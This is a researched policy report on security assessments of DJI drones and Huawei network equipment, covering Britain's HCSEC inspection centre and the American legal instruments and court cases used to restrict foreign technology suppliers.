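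The German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited some of the same models, including the Mini 2, in 2022, and confirmed that they met two security standards for connected devices. The audit doesn't contradict the university paper, because the standards require sensible practices, such as a secure way of installing updates, while the researchers looked for mistakes in the code.

In January 2024 CISA and the FBI advised operators of critical infrastructure to buy drones from approved domestic vendors instead of Chinese ones. According to Defense Daily's *CISA, FBI Warn Critical Infrastructure Owners And Operators Of Risks*, the agencies argued that Chinese law lets the state obtain data that Chinese companies hold. This compulsion argument does not depend on the results of security tests.

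### The 2026 test

The most thorough published test, OnDefend's *DJI Security Assessment* (2026), is also the most recent. DJI commissioned OnDefend, an American security firm, to test the Air 3S, a consumer drone, and the Matrice 4E, a drone for businesses, with their controllers and apps. The work ran from 21 October 2025 to 13 March 2026. OnDefend bought the consumer units without telling DJI and took the others from dealers' stock, which made it hard for DJI to supply specially prepared ones. The testers recorded all traffic at a Wi-Fi access point, decompiled the apps, and tried to break into the controllers. They also scanned the radio spectrum from 1 MHz to 6 GHz and removed parts one at a time until they had traced each unexpected signal to a component. A utility worried about undocumented radios in its inverters could ask for the same procedure.

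OnDefend found no evidence of backdoors, of data leaving the United States or of a workable way to hijack the aircraft. It recorded ten low-risk findings and thirteen lesser observations. Two of the low-risk findings concerned Local Data Mode. With this mode on, the flight app sent no user data to the internet, but the controller's operating system and other programs could still go online. OnDefend therefore told operators who want complete isolation to switch off the controller's network connection as well.

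According to DJI's *Security Audits & Certifications*, FTI's 2024 test found no outbound traffic in this mode. FTI used a different controller, so both results could be correct. sUAS News goes too far in treating OnDefend's finding as disproof of DJI's old promises about the Government Edition, which OnDefend did not test.

OnDefend saw connections only to addresses in the United States, but some belonged to content delivery networks associated with the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent. An address shows where the first server is, but not where the data goes afterwards. Booz Allen acknowledged in 2020 that custody of data in cloud services is "very difficult to verify".

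### Why the results seem to conflict

| Assessment | Paid for by | Product examined | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE, 2017 | US government | None | Press reports and one industry source | DJI "likely" gives data to the Chinese government |
| Kivu, 2018 | DJI, through its lawyers | Four consumer drones, GO 4 app 4.1.22 | Traffic analysis, access to source code | Users control pictures and logs; diagnostic data went to China |
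| Department of the Interior, 2019 | US government | Two Government Edition models | Flights; data tests by partners | Acceptable for non-sensitive work, in the tested version only |
| Idaho National Laboratory, 2019 | CISA | The same two models and two other drones | Limited leak test | No leak found |
| Booz Allen Hamilton, 2020 | PrecisionHawk | Two Government Edition models, Mavic 2 Enterprise | Security testing, partial retest | No link to DJI or China; a firmware route that later updates addressed |
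| Synacktiv and GRIMM, 2020 | Unnamed technology vendor | GO 4 app for Android | Code analysis | App could install software outside Google's store |
| FTI Consulting, 2020 and 2024 | DJI | Apps and devices; Mavic 3T in 2024 | Source code review, traffic analysis | Local Data Mode works |
| Pentagon report, 2021 | US government | Two Government Edition models | Not published | No malicious code; the Pentagon disavowed the report |
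| Schiller and colleagues, 2023 | University research | Several consumer models | Firmware analysis, malformed commands | 16 vulnerabilities |
| CISA and FBI, 2024 | US government | None | Reasoning from Chinese law | Buy from approved domestic vendors |
| OnDefend, 2026 | DJI | Air 3S and Matrice 4E | Traffic, code, radio scan, teardown | Nothing above low risk |

Much of the disagreement about the security of DJI drones arises because the assessments covered different products. The Idaho laboratory's result and the 2019 warning to companies about Chinese-made drones both came from DHS, and Defense Daily called the warning a "stark departure" from the test. But the laboratory had tested a special edition that a federal department configured and kept offline. A power company that bought a Mavic from a shop had none of those protections, so the test result and the warning could both be right.

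The testers also looked for different things. Booz Allen checked where the drone's data went, and Synacktiv checked what DJI could do to the phone. A product can pass the first test and fail the second, because a maker that receives no data now may still be able to install new software later. CISA and the FBI based their 2024 advice on what Chinese law lets the state demand from a company, and a packet capture can't refute that concern. ICE claimed that DJI was probably already handing over data. A traffic test can check that kind of claim, but the investigators relied on their source and press reports.

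Who paid for a study matters too, though less than its scope. DJI commissioned several of the reassuring studies, and a competitor's agency helped to spread a damaging one. Most of the technical findings are specific enough for someone else to check, and GRIMM did check Synacktiv's. Buyers should be suspicious of the summaries. DJI's page of security certificates, for example, includes three for a robot vacuum cleaner and two for an online fleet-management service, none of which covers a drone.

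### Why a clean test cannot settle the risk from updates

Suppose a police force buys ten drones and pays a laboratory to test one. The laboratory records the drone's data traffic, reads what it can of the code and opens the case. It finds nothing wrong with the installed software, version 1. Weeks later the maker releases version 2, and each drone checks the maker's digital signature and installs the file. The signature check doesn't examine what the code does, so a hostile version 2 would pass too.

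Good product security doesn't protect buyers from the maker. OnDefend credited DJI's controllers with resisting every attempt to modify their firmware. That resistance keeps thieves and hackers out, but it also means only the maker can change the software.

Testing version 2 as well is worthwhile, but it could still miss problems. The maker could send an altered file only to drones registered to the police, while the drone the laboratory bought anonymously receives the ordinary one. A single version can also behave differently in different places or on instructions from a server. Kivu found an innocent example in the GO 4 app, which was designed to contact different servers when someone flew in China. Kivu tested the app only in the United States.

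Security test results also go out of date. OnDefend's test lasted 143 days, and its report is dated 14 May 2026, 205 days after the work began. If a maker released new firmware every 90 days, a laboratory working at that pace would publish its results at least two versions late. OnDefend recommends a full test of every hardware and firmware version, and wrote that its assessment "cannot accurately measure security and data privacy into the future". Britain tried something closer to permanent inspection with Huawei.

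A test that finds no problems is still useful to a buyer. It can rule out crude data collection in the tested version, and a maker that wanted to do harm would then have to add the code later, in a signed file that a customer might keep and study. A company that cares about its exports would hesitate to leave such evidence, though fear of discovery would restrain it much less at the start of a war.

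The buyer can reduce the remaining risk by controlling updates. Interior's staff loaded firmware by hand with a program that ran without connecting to DJI's servers, according to pages of the department's test report quoted in Winter (2019). This prevents unexpected changes and gives the buyer time to test updates, but it also delays fixes. The buyer should block downloads with its own equipment, because Booz Allen found that DJI's locked-down edition could still fetch ordinary firmware. CISA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for Operating Commercial Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UASs)* advises operators to check a file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, before installing it. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the maker published, so the check protects against third parties but not against the maker.

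Flying offline closes both the update channel and the route for leaking data, provided the operator disconnects the whole controller and not just the app. Some functions are easy to take offline. Booz Allen's testers saw connections to map providers, for example, and its remedy was to switch map services off, DRONELIFE reports. An offline drone may still broadcast its operator's position over DroneID, which matters to a police team on a surveillance job.

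Storing data locally limits the damage if a device connects to a network. Interior allowed no drone onto its network, and staff carried the recordings by hand to government computers, which scanned them for malware. It also flew the DJI models only where the pictures were fit for publication, so a leak would have done little harm. A ministry with sensitive sites can't limit its flights this way, so it would have to rely more on the other measures.

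### The review that Congress ordered

Section 1709 of the American defence act for 2025, which became law in December 2024, gave the security agencies one year to decide whether equipment from DJI and Autel posed an unacceptable risk. If they made no decision by then, the companies' products would go onto the Covered List automatically. The act did not say which agency should do the work, according to Videomaker's *DJI drone security audit finds zero critical risks*, and Digital Camera World reports that no agency conducted the promised review.

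The decision came just before the deadline, but through a different process. On 21 December 2025 a group of agencies that the White House had convened declared all foreign-made drones an unacceptable risk and included the equipment named in section 1709. The FCC accepted this as meeting the act's requirement because several of the security agencies named in the law had concurred, and it listed the products the next day. The determination cites the use of drones in Ukraine, drug smuggling, the coming World Cup and Olympics, foreign laws and the danger of hostile updates, but no test of a DJI drone. Mayer Brown's *Foreign-Produced UAS and Critical Components Added to FCC's Covered List* (2026) notes that outsiders do not know which agencies or officials took part.

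DJI, which is suing the FCC, complains that the government identified no specific, documented vulnerability, according to PetaPixel's *Independent Audit Finds No Security Basis for Restricting DJI in the USA* (2026). That is correct as far as the public documents show. DJI's *Get The Facts* also calls its product "proven safe again and again", which claims more than OnDefend's report supports, since the report covers only two models and one testing period.

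The government has not responded directly to the OnDefend test. The closest it came was in the determination, where the agencies wrote that they had "no assurance" that foreign states would not withhold updates, tamper with particular devices or quietly degrade them. That is a sound account of what testing can't rule out, but a weaker reason for skipping the review. The agencies could have examined matters that don't change with each firmware version, such as who holds DJI's signing keys, whether the company can send an update to a single customer, and how it has handled requests from Chinese authorities. The answers might have supported the ban, and they would have given DJI and its customers something specific to dispute.

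Officials do accept testing in other cases. In January 2026 the Pentagon exempted drones on its Blue UAS list, which it has checked and approved for government purchase and describes as "validated as cyber-secure". These drones also receive updates, so the agencies evidently trust their manufacturers not to misuse the update channel. A security test of the aircraft cannot provide a basis for that trust. The Department of the Interior saw a danger in relying on such trust. In its 2021 letter it argued that bans by country of origin can give suppliers elsewhere a "free-pass", leaving an opening for an attacker who gets into their supply chains instead.

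## Inspecting a supplier for years: the British centre that examined Huawei

From 2010 the British government tried to keep pace with software updates by assigning a permanent team of inspectors to one supplier, Huawei, which had sold equipment to most of the country's big phone and broadband companies. The team read Huawei's source code, tried to break into its products and aimed to re-examine each product at least every two years. Its overseers published annual reports from 2015 to 2021 that describe in some detail what the inspectors achieved.

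### Who paid, who worked there and who watched them

Huawei became a major supplier in Britain after it won work on a big upgrade of BT's network in 2004. As its sales grew, the government wanted reassurance, and in 2010 it agreed with Huawei to set up the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened that November in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned the centre, paid for it and employed its staff, 39 people at the end of 2019. But the staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, and their main duty was to satisfy GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. The centre's managing director had spent 40 years at GCHQ, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, later took over the government's side of the work. From here on, NCSC means this British body,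 not the American counterintelligence centre with the same initials.

In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei employed its own inspectors, and recommended that GCHQ employ them instead. Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, reviewed the proposal and rejected it in the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013). He thought the inspectors would lose full access to Huawei's code and engineers if they worked for anyone else, partly because Huawei had signed non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of its suppliers. He also worried that taxpayers could face commercial liabilities if GCHQ in effect stood between Huawei and its customers.

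Darroch recommended stronger supervision instead, and the Oversight Board began work in early 2014. A GCHQ official chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government departments, Huawei, BT and Vodafone. GCHQ made the final decision if members disagreed. The board set the centre's objectives and reported to the National Security Adviser every year. It also hired the accountants Ernst & Young to check that Huawei's head office was not interfering. The accountants never reported a major problem, though they found that in 2019 Huawei had received three reports on low-impact flaws before the government and the phone companies did.

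Inspectors normally sent their findings to NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's engineers at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, they could withhold the details from Huawei so that British operators could protect themselves first. They did this in 2019.

The board could not tell operators what to buy. One operator installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, expecting to upgrade to a version the centre could examine. The operator had still not upgraded when the board published its *Annual Report 2018* (2018).

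### Checking that the inspected code is the running code

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler then turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that the equipment runs. The inspectors in Banbury read source code, but British networks ran binaries that Huawei had built in China. A maker that wanted to hide a backdoor could leave it out of the source code it gave the inspectors.

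Suppose the source code for a router's login accepts only the stored password, but the binary on the router also accepts a fixed password known only to the maker. Nobody could find that extra rule by reading the source code, so the inspectors compile the code themselves and compare the result with the file on the router. This comparison is called a test of binary equivalence. If the two files differ only in eight bytes that record the time of the build, they count as equivalent. If sixty bytes inside the login check differ as well, the inspectors have found the extra rule. The test becomes useless if the compiler gives a different result every time, because those sixty bytes are easy to miss among 200,000 harmless ones.

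Huawei's products failed this test for years, at first because a team at its head office had been sending the centre only part of the source code, the part for features that British operators had bought. This emerged when the centre tried the comparison in 2011. Huawei agreed in December 2016 to hand over everything, and finished a year later. All the new packages contained more code than the old ones.

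The inspectors then found that they could not reproduce Huawei's builds, and that Huawei could not reliably repeat them either. The board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) described old compilers whose output could vary from the same source code, and build machines cluttered with leftovers from earlier work. Some components with the same version number differed significantly.

By 2018 the engineers had achieved a repeatable build for one product, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install that version, because it depended on software their networks did not have. The centre had checked eight builds by the end of 2019, according to the board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei promised to extend the practice to all the network products it sold in Britain from December 2020. NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei was matching the files as a special project for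 Britain rather than as a normal part of making software.

A successful match shows only that the inspectors read the right code. They still have to find any flaws in it and repeat the comparison for every release. In 2019 Britain's four mobile operators used five versions of Huawei's 5G base station between them, and the centre had to analyse each one.

### What the inspectors found

| Year of the work | Products evaluated | Builds matched to source code | The board's conclusion |
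|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 5 | None | Risks "sufficiently mitigated" |
| 2017 | 27 | 1 | "Only limited assurance" |
| 2018 | 39 | 1 | Limited assurance; future products will be hard to manage |
| 2019 | 42 | 8 | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | 24 (during the pandemic) | 8 | "No overall improvement" in quality |

In its 2017 report, the board still judged that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. It changed its mind a year later because of the trouble with builds and because Huawei was using outside software whose support would end while the products were still in use.

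The 2019 report has the most detail. Inspectors compared two versions of the software for Huawei's 4G base station, the equipment at a mast that communicates with phones. The later version should have contained the company's improvements. Both used OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts connections. A well-run product has one up-to-date copy, so engineers need to fix a flaw in only one place. The earlier version of Huawei's software had 70 full copies of four OpenSSL releases and 304 partial copies of 14 releases. The later version had six full copies and 17 partial ones. That was a big improvement, but the new software still appeared to contain ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating back to 2006.

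The inspectors also counted how often the later software used safe and unsafe functions to copy data in memory. A safe function checks that the data will fit into the space reserved for it. Without that check, an attacker who sends an overlong message may be able to overwrite neighbouring memory and crash the equipment or take control of it. On a circuit board that handled traffic from outside, the software called safe copying functions more than 5,000 times and unsafe ones more than 600 times, so about 11 per cent of the calls were unsafe. For functions that copy text, the unsafe share was about 22 per cent.

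Huawei's own coding rules forbade unsafe functions. Some programmers had got round the rule by creating a function with "SAFE" in its name that called an unsafe one. The board suspected that developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice".

Some of the problems took years to remove. Many circuit boards in British networks ran an old operating system in which all programs shared the same memory, so a flaw in one exposed the rest. NCSC noticed that support for the system was about to end, which Huawei had not, and replacement began only 18 months later. Huawei and the operators dealt with 17 per cent of the affected boards by the end of 2019 and another 35 per cent during 2020. A further 23 per cent reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter still to do.

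The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. The NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and a few badly written components. The worst flaws of 2019 were in broadband equipment and could be reached from an ordinary user's connection. Huawei fixed them, but the fix added a command that switched off other protections.

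Huawei accepted the criticism and promised in 2018 to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The board never saw a plan that convinced it and pointed out that similar promises since 2012 had changed little. According to the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), Huawei fixed every vulnerability that the centre reported in 2020, but the inspectors kept finding signs of the same underlying problems.

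### Bad engineering or a hostile state

NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering, and wrote in both the 2019 and 2020 reports that it did not believe they were the result of Chinese state interference. It warned that a range of attackers could exploit the defects but, as far as it knew, nobody had done so in Britain.

Huawei (2019) claimed more than this. Its chairman, Guo Ping, said the 2019 report showed that the company's equipment "has no backdoors", but the board had not said so. NCSC's statement was about the defects that the inspectors had found, and by then they had matched the source code to the finished software for only one product. A deliberate defect can also look like an innocent mistake in code, as the dispute over Vodafone's routers showed. The official view is good evidence that Huawei wrote careless software, but weaker evidence that nobody had hidden anything in it.

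Other manufacturers may be just as careless. In *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure* (2020), John Gilmore, an American software developer and digital-rights campaigner, wrote that he saw "typical industry-wide security issues" in the 2019 report. The centre examined only Huawei's products, so its reports cannot show whether other manufacturers have the same problems. They give an operator no reason to assume that Ericsson or Nokia, the suppliers most likely to replace Huawei, write better code.

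### The cap, the chip rule and the removal order

On 28 January 2020, after the bad reports, the British government announced limits on "high-risk vendors", including Huawei, rather than a ban. The inspections would continue, and operators had to keep these vendors' equipment out of the core, the central systems that manage the network and handle its most sensitive data. They could use it in the access network, which connects phones to the core, for at most 35 per cent of their 5G base stations and 35 per cent of the traffic.

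The NCSC told MPs that the 35 per cent cap was a judgement, not a scientific calculation, and that cyber security grounds alone could not justify excluding Huawei completely, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *The Security of 5G* (2020). American officials disagreed, and 42 members of Congress wrote to British MPs to urge a reversal.

An American export rule changed the British government's policy within months. The United States had put Huawei on its Entity List, an export blacklist, in May 2019, but this did limited damage because Huawei had stockpiled parts and could replace many American components with its own designs. Huawei relied on outside factories to make the chips it designed, and those factories used American technology. On 15 May 2020 the US Commerce Department required a licence for any factory worldwide that used controlled American technology to make Huawei-designed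 chips for the company.

In July, NCSC published its reasons for changing its advice. The new rule seemed to stop Huawei from sending equipment, designs and binaries to its own inspectors, since the centre belonged to Huawei's British company, which was also on the Entity List. Huawei solved this on 1 November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company that was not on the list.

The chips were a harder problem. Huawei could buy ordinary processors from other companies, but it would then have to redesign old products around them, and NCSC had little confidence, given Huawei's engineering record, that it could do this safely. The United States could also easily extend the rule to cover those processors. Huawei could instead make chips without American technology, but it would have to recreate both the design software and the factory machinery, which NCSC thought would normally take decades.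 If Huawei managed it in a couple of years, the inspectors would have to examine untested tools as well as the products made with them. A team of about 40 could not do that, and qualified people were too scarce for the team to grow fast enough.

NCSC therefore advised operators not to use the redesigned 5G equipment. It made a temporary exception for fibre broadband, where Nokia was the only established alternative and relying on one supplier seemed the greater danger. It also considered removing all Huawei equipment from the country's networks, but concluded that doing so quickly would be riskier than leaving the equipment in place.

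On 14 July 2020 the government banned operators from buying Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and ordered them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Ministers put the combined cost of these measures and the limits set in January at up to £2 billion. NCSC's published analysis supports the ban on purchases much better than the removal, since NCSC had been prepared to go on managing the risk from 5G equipment already in use. The long deadline did at least avoid the hasty replacement NCSC had warned against.

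*The UK's New Way on Huawei*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, attributes the decision to the effect of sanctions on supply, not to a fundamental rethink of technical security. The Defence Committee concluded that geopolitics had also shaped the policy. Both explanations can be true, because the American rule put political pressure on Britain and also made Huawei's future products harder to inspect.

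### How far the removal has got

The order covers only 5G, but BT and Vodafone had built 5G on top of their 4G networks. In 2020 BT had about 19,000 4G base stations, two-thirds of them from Huawei, and Vodafone had 18,000, a third of them from Huawei. Vodafone's technology chief told MPs that the company would have to replace its Huawei 4G base stations as it installed 5G from another supplier.

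In October 2022 the government sent legally binding notices to 35 telecom companies. The notices kept the 2027 deadline for removing Huawei equipment from 5G networks but extended the deadline for core networks by eleven months, to the end of 2023.

Public reports on the inspections have since stopped. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeats a *Telegraph* report that Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, decided to stop publishing the Oversight Board's findings after 2021. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* adds that it was unclear whether anyone was still writing the annual report, although work in Banbury continued. The 2021 report does not count the Huawei 5G equipment still in use, so it cannot be used to judge whether operators will meet the deadline, which is about a year away.

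### Whether inspection worked

In 2019 the Oversight Board called the discovery of so many defects a sign of "the model working properly", and Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* made the same point. This view has considerable merit. Operators learned of hundreds of weaknesses and could plan around them, whereas customers in a country without inspectors would have had the same equipment and known less about it. The inspectors also got Huawei to reduce its duplicate components and rewrite some of its worst broadband code.

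The case against the centre is that it existed to give assurance, and from 2018 the board could offer very little. In 2010 British officials told Huawei to bring order to its software builds, and a decade later they still doubted that its improvements would last. The inspectors also depended on the company's co-operation. According to the 2021 report, a contractual matter had limited NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. Both views of the centre fit the record, because finding flaws in a product is easier than vouching for it. A government that copies the centre can expect a long list of repairs for equipment it already has, but it should not count on inspectors to vouch for the next generation.

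## Choosing the legal instrument and giving reasons for it

The British government could publish its reasons for dropping Huawei because inspectors had been writing reports on the company for years. Most governments have much less evidence to publish when they restrict a supplier. The choice of legal instrument then matters a great deal, because it determines who must comply, what happens to equipment already in use and how much of the case against it the supplier can see. The United States has many instruments, and its officials often apply several to one company. By the end of 2025 DJI faced the drone purchasing laws, a Pentagon blacklist and the FCC's Covered List, and a successful challenge to one would have left the others in force.

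### The American instruments side by side

The widest differences concern the installed base, the equipment already bought and in use when a rule takes effect.

| Instrument | Trigger | Who must comply | Installed base | Exceptions | How a supplier can fight it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 of the 2019 defence act, part A | Congress named five Chinese companies | Federal agencies | May stay, but agencies cannot renew the contracts | Equipment that cannot route or read user data; links to other carriers' networks | Sue over the statute |
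| Section 889, part B | The same five companies | Companies with federal contracts, throughout their business | Must go if the company wants new contracts | As for part A | Sue over the statute |
| Drone purchasing laws (sections 848 and 817, American Security Drone Act) | The maker's country or Chinese control; for the Pentagon, also the origin of key parts | Federal agencies, Pentagon contractors, users of federal grants | Agencies must stop flying it | Testing, counter-drone work, intelligence; individual waivers | Sue over the statute or its application |
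| Covered List | A national security determination or an act of Congress | Sellers | Owners may keep it | Products that the Pentagon or DHS clears | Petition the FCC, then go to an appeals court |
| FASCSA order | Advice from a council of agencies, then an order from DHS, the Pentagon or the intelligence director | The agencies covered and their contractors | Must go if the order requires removal | Agency waivers | Reply within 30 days of notice; appeal within 60 days of the order |
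| Section 1260H list | A Pentagon finding that a company is a "Chinese military company" | The Pentagon and DHS; the Energy Department for funding | May stay | Pentagon waivers | Go to a district court; since August 2026, also reply before listing |
| Commerce Department supply-chain rules | A finding of unacceptable risk in products under a "foreign adversary" | Anyone doing business in the United States | Commerce can cut off updates | Special authorizations | Reply to a preliminary finding, then sue |

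Part B of section 889 reaches furthest into private business. Part A stops an agency from buying a Huawei switch, while part B stops it from contracting with an organization that relies on one, even for work unrelated to the government. A university with a Huawei switch running the network in a student hall may have to replace it before it can sign a contract with the army. The university must make a "reasonable inquiry" into what it owns, but this only means checking information it already has, with no outside audit required. The main contractor must pass part A on to its subcontractors and suppliers (a "flow-down"), but not part B, so part B doesn't cover the subcontractors' own networks. Congress has written a similar two-part ban on certain Chinese chips, which starts in December 2027.

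The laws on buying drones cover parts as well as brands. Under section 848 of the defence act for 2020, the Pentagon may not buy an American-assembled drone if its flight controller, radio or camera came from China. Section 817 of the act for 2023 extended the ban to contractors' work for the Pentagon. The American Security Drone Act, which binds all federal agencies, lapses in December 2028 unless Congress renews it.

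Even together, these rules do not stop a city police force from flying a DJI drone it bought in 2023. The force can no longer spend federal grants on the drone, but only the city or the state could order the force to stop flying it.

A FASCSA order, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, comes closest to an ordinary legal procedure. A council of agencies studies a supplier and recommends that the government exclude it from purchases, remove its products, or both. The supplier gets notice and can respond before the decision. Contractors must check a government website for new orders at least every three months and require subcontractors to do the same. The government took almost seven years to publish its first order, in September 2025, against Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. The Director of National Intelligence issued that order and it covered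 intelligence work, so a hospital could keep using Acronis. The DeepSeek order of 2026 applied the same act to civilian agencies.

The 2018 act also gave agency heads the power to exclude a supplier from particular purchases, even if the supplier is not foreign. Anthropic, an American AI company, challenged its designation as a supply-chain risk under this power in the federal appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2026, a federal court in California had already issued a preliminary injunction blocking a separate designation under a military purchasing statute. Anyone drafting a broad "supply-chain risk" power should expect later officials to use it against domestic suppliers.

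The Commerce Department's rules on information technology supply chains cover private deals too. In June 2024 the department used them against Kaspersky, banning sales to new customers from that July and software updates from the end of September. Owners could legally keep the antivirus program, but it soon became much less useful without updates. In January 2025 the department chose a slower method for cars with Chinese or Russian connected systems, with a ban that starts with model year 2027 for software and 2030 for hardware. The Kaspersky method closes a hostile update channel quickly, but it leaves known flaws unfixed in products that owners do not replace.

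### The drone listing of December 2025, step by step

Congress requires the FCC to add a product to the Covered List once security agencies, or Congress itself, decide that the product poses an unacceptable risk, according to the FCC's *Respondents’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026). The agencies' finding is called a national security determination, and the FCC's staff acted on the one for drones within a day. The FCC maintains that it has no discretion once it receives such a finding, so a manufacturer that asks it for reasons is asking an agency that considers its own role clerical.

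The agencies listed whole drones and their components, including flight controllers, radios and other communications systems, ground stations, navigation systems, cameras and other sensors, batteries, motors and any associated software. The definition "includes but is not limited to" these parts, so an American firm that assembles drones from imported parts cannot tell from the text which other parts are covered. A footnote to the Covered List narrows such categories to equipment that can handle user data, can help to disrupt a network remotely or otherwise poses an unacceptable risk, but the last condition is too open-ended to resolve the uncertainty.

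Models with an existing authorization stayed on sale, except for some DJI products. According to DJI's *Petitioners’ Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the FCC set aside authorizations that DJI products had received in the previous 30 days. This affected 14 products, nine of which were not drones. The FCC could include those nine because the December entry also covers all communications and video surveillance equipment from DJI and Autel, the companies that Congress had named. DJI's own estimates, made as a litigant, were that it would lose $700 million from the 14 products and another $860 million in 2026 from 25 new models that it could not launch.

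In October 2025, two months before the drone listing, the FCC adopted a procedure for limiting existing authorizations. It can now ban the import, advertising and sale of an approved model without revoking its authorization, so owners may keep using what they have. The FCC first used the procedure on 16 July 2026, when it ordered a stop to sales of equipment that had joined the Covered List by 2024 and been authorized before the stricter rules of 2022 (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology*, 2026). It allowed only ten days after publication, reasoning that a longer delay would encourage importers to rush in more stock.

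The FCC turned next to drones. On 17 July it proposed to stop sales by nine companies, and on 21 July it proposed the same for foreign drones that it considers "military-grade". The FCC (2026) would apply that label to docking stations, drones of 55 pounds or more, and any drone that can spray crops, carry thermal cameras or lidar (laser distance measurement), or fly in coordinated groups. Farmers, surveyors and fire departments use drones with several of these features for ordinary work. According to Rupprecht Law (2026), a firm that advises drone operators, sales would end 180 days after publication of the proposal, in about late January 2027. Imports for the federal government's own use would remain legal, so a feature that bars a fire department from buying a drone would not by itself bar a federal agency.

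On 7 January 2026, within weeks of the listing, the Pentagon cleared two groups of products for exemption (FCC, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft*, 2026). One was everything on the Blue UAS list, whose products undergo penetration testing, in which testers try to break into them. The other was drones and parts that qualify as domestic under the Buy American rules. Both exemptions were due to end on 1 January 2027, but on 21 July 2026 the Pentagon extended them to 1 January 2028 (FCC, 2026). Foreign makers can also request approval for individual products, and these approvals no longer have an end date, provided that the maker keeps to its plan for moving production to the United States. Toy drones had been removed from the list in June.

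None of the January exemptions helps DJI or Autel, because the Pentagon excluded the equipment that Congress had named. A DJI drone built in Ohio from American parts would still be on the list.

### What the courts have required

Companies have had little success challenging bans passed by Congress. Kaspersky argued that a law banning its software was an unconstitutional punishment without trial, and lost in 2018. Huawei made the same argument against section 889, and a federal judge in Texas rejected it in February 2020. Courts have been stricter with agencies, which must stay within the law they apply and explain their decisions.

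In *Hikvision USA v. FCC* (2024), two Chinese-owned camera makers, Hikvision and Dahua, challenged the FCC's refusal to authorize their new products. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, left both companies on the Covered List because Congress had endorsed the list as it stood. But the law covered their cameras only for certain purposes, such as guarding "critical infrastructure", and the FCC had defined that term so broadly that it included much of the economy. The court struck down the definition and told the agency to justify a narrower one. A ministry that uses "critical infrastructure" in a rule should say which sites it means.

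DJI sued the Pentagon over its place on the section 1260H list, which names companies that the defence secretary considers Chinese military companies. The Pentagon listed DJI in 2022 without warning, and again in January 2024 and January 2025. DroneXL's *DJI takes FCC to court* (2026) reports that a district judge upheld the listing in September 2025, even though he rejected most of the Pentagon's claims about Communist Party control and military links.

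On 14 August 2026, in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the D.C. Circuit sent part of the case back. The first of the Pentagon's two findings was that DJI receives government help through China's military planning system. The public evidence was a news article that described DJI as one of 1,636 officially recognized technology centres and listed the subsidies and tax breaks such centres receive. The court found this sufficient because an agency needs only evidence that a reasonable person might accept.

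The second finding was that DJI contributes to the Chinese defence industry. In the public version of the Pentagon's report, officials had blacked out every word of that section except the heading. The district judge had filled the gap with arguments from the government's lawyers and facts from elsewhere in the report. Garcia held that a court may not do this and must judge an agency by the reasons the agency itself gave, because the hidden reasons might have nothing to do with those arguments and facts.

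DJI stays on the list while the district judge reviews the classified pages, which he can now read, and he may still uphold the listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *DJI scores a win in fight against US ban*. The win is also narrow because both sides had agreed that the law requires a separate finding of contribution, so the court assumed this without deciding it. The Pentagon had already published a new list in June 2026 with new reasons, including an affiliation with the People's Armed Police, a Chinese paramilitary force. The ruling also does not affect the separate FCC listing (McNabb, 2026).

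DJI also complained that it had no chance to reply before it was listed, and lost. Four days later Hesai, a Chinese maker of lidar sensors for cars, won on the same complaint. Under American case law, a company that the government has publicly discredited must show a further injury before it can claim a right to be heard. It must have either lost a legal right, such as eligibility for government contracts, or suffered damage that all but closes its business. DJI's lawyers had argued only the second injury, which is hard for the market leader to prove. Hesai argued the first, and could prove it from the statutes that shut listed companies out of contracts.

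Garcia (2026) wrote in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* that before the Pentagon makes a listing final, it must give the company notice, disclose the unclassified material it intends to rely on and allow a meaningful reply. It may postpone these steps only if it can show specifically why an early warning would do harm. Hesai did not have to prove that its reply would have changed anything. But the court left the listing in place while the Pentagon repeated the procedure.

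Another judge went further in August and temporarily barred the Pentagon from listing the Chinese biotechnology company WuXi AppTec, because the government lacked evidence. Godoy and Freifeld (2026), in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*, count 188 companies on the June list and report that Alibaba, the e-commerce company, has also sued. Being listed will matter more in 2027, when the Pentagon's ban on direct contracts widens to cover listed companies' products bought through third parties.

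So far, the dispute over DJI's challenge to the Covered List has been about whether a court may hear it yet. DJI asked the FCC to reconsider the listing in January 2026 and went to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in February. In March the FCC asked that court to dismiss the case, arguing that its staff had made the listing, that the full Commission had not yet reviewed it, and that a company cannot ask an agency and a court for the same relief at once. DJI replied that the ban took effect on the day of publication and that the FCC has no deadline to answer, so the agency could avoid review indefinitely by not answering. DJI suggested pausing the case for six months.

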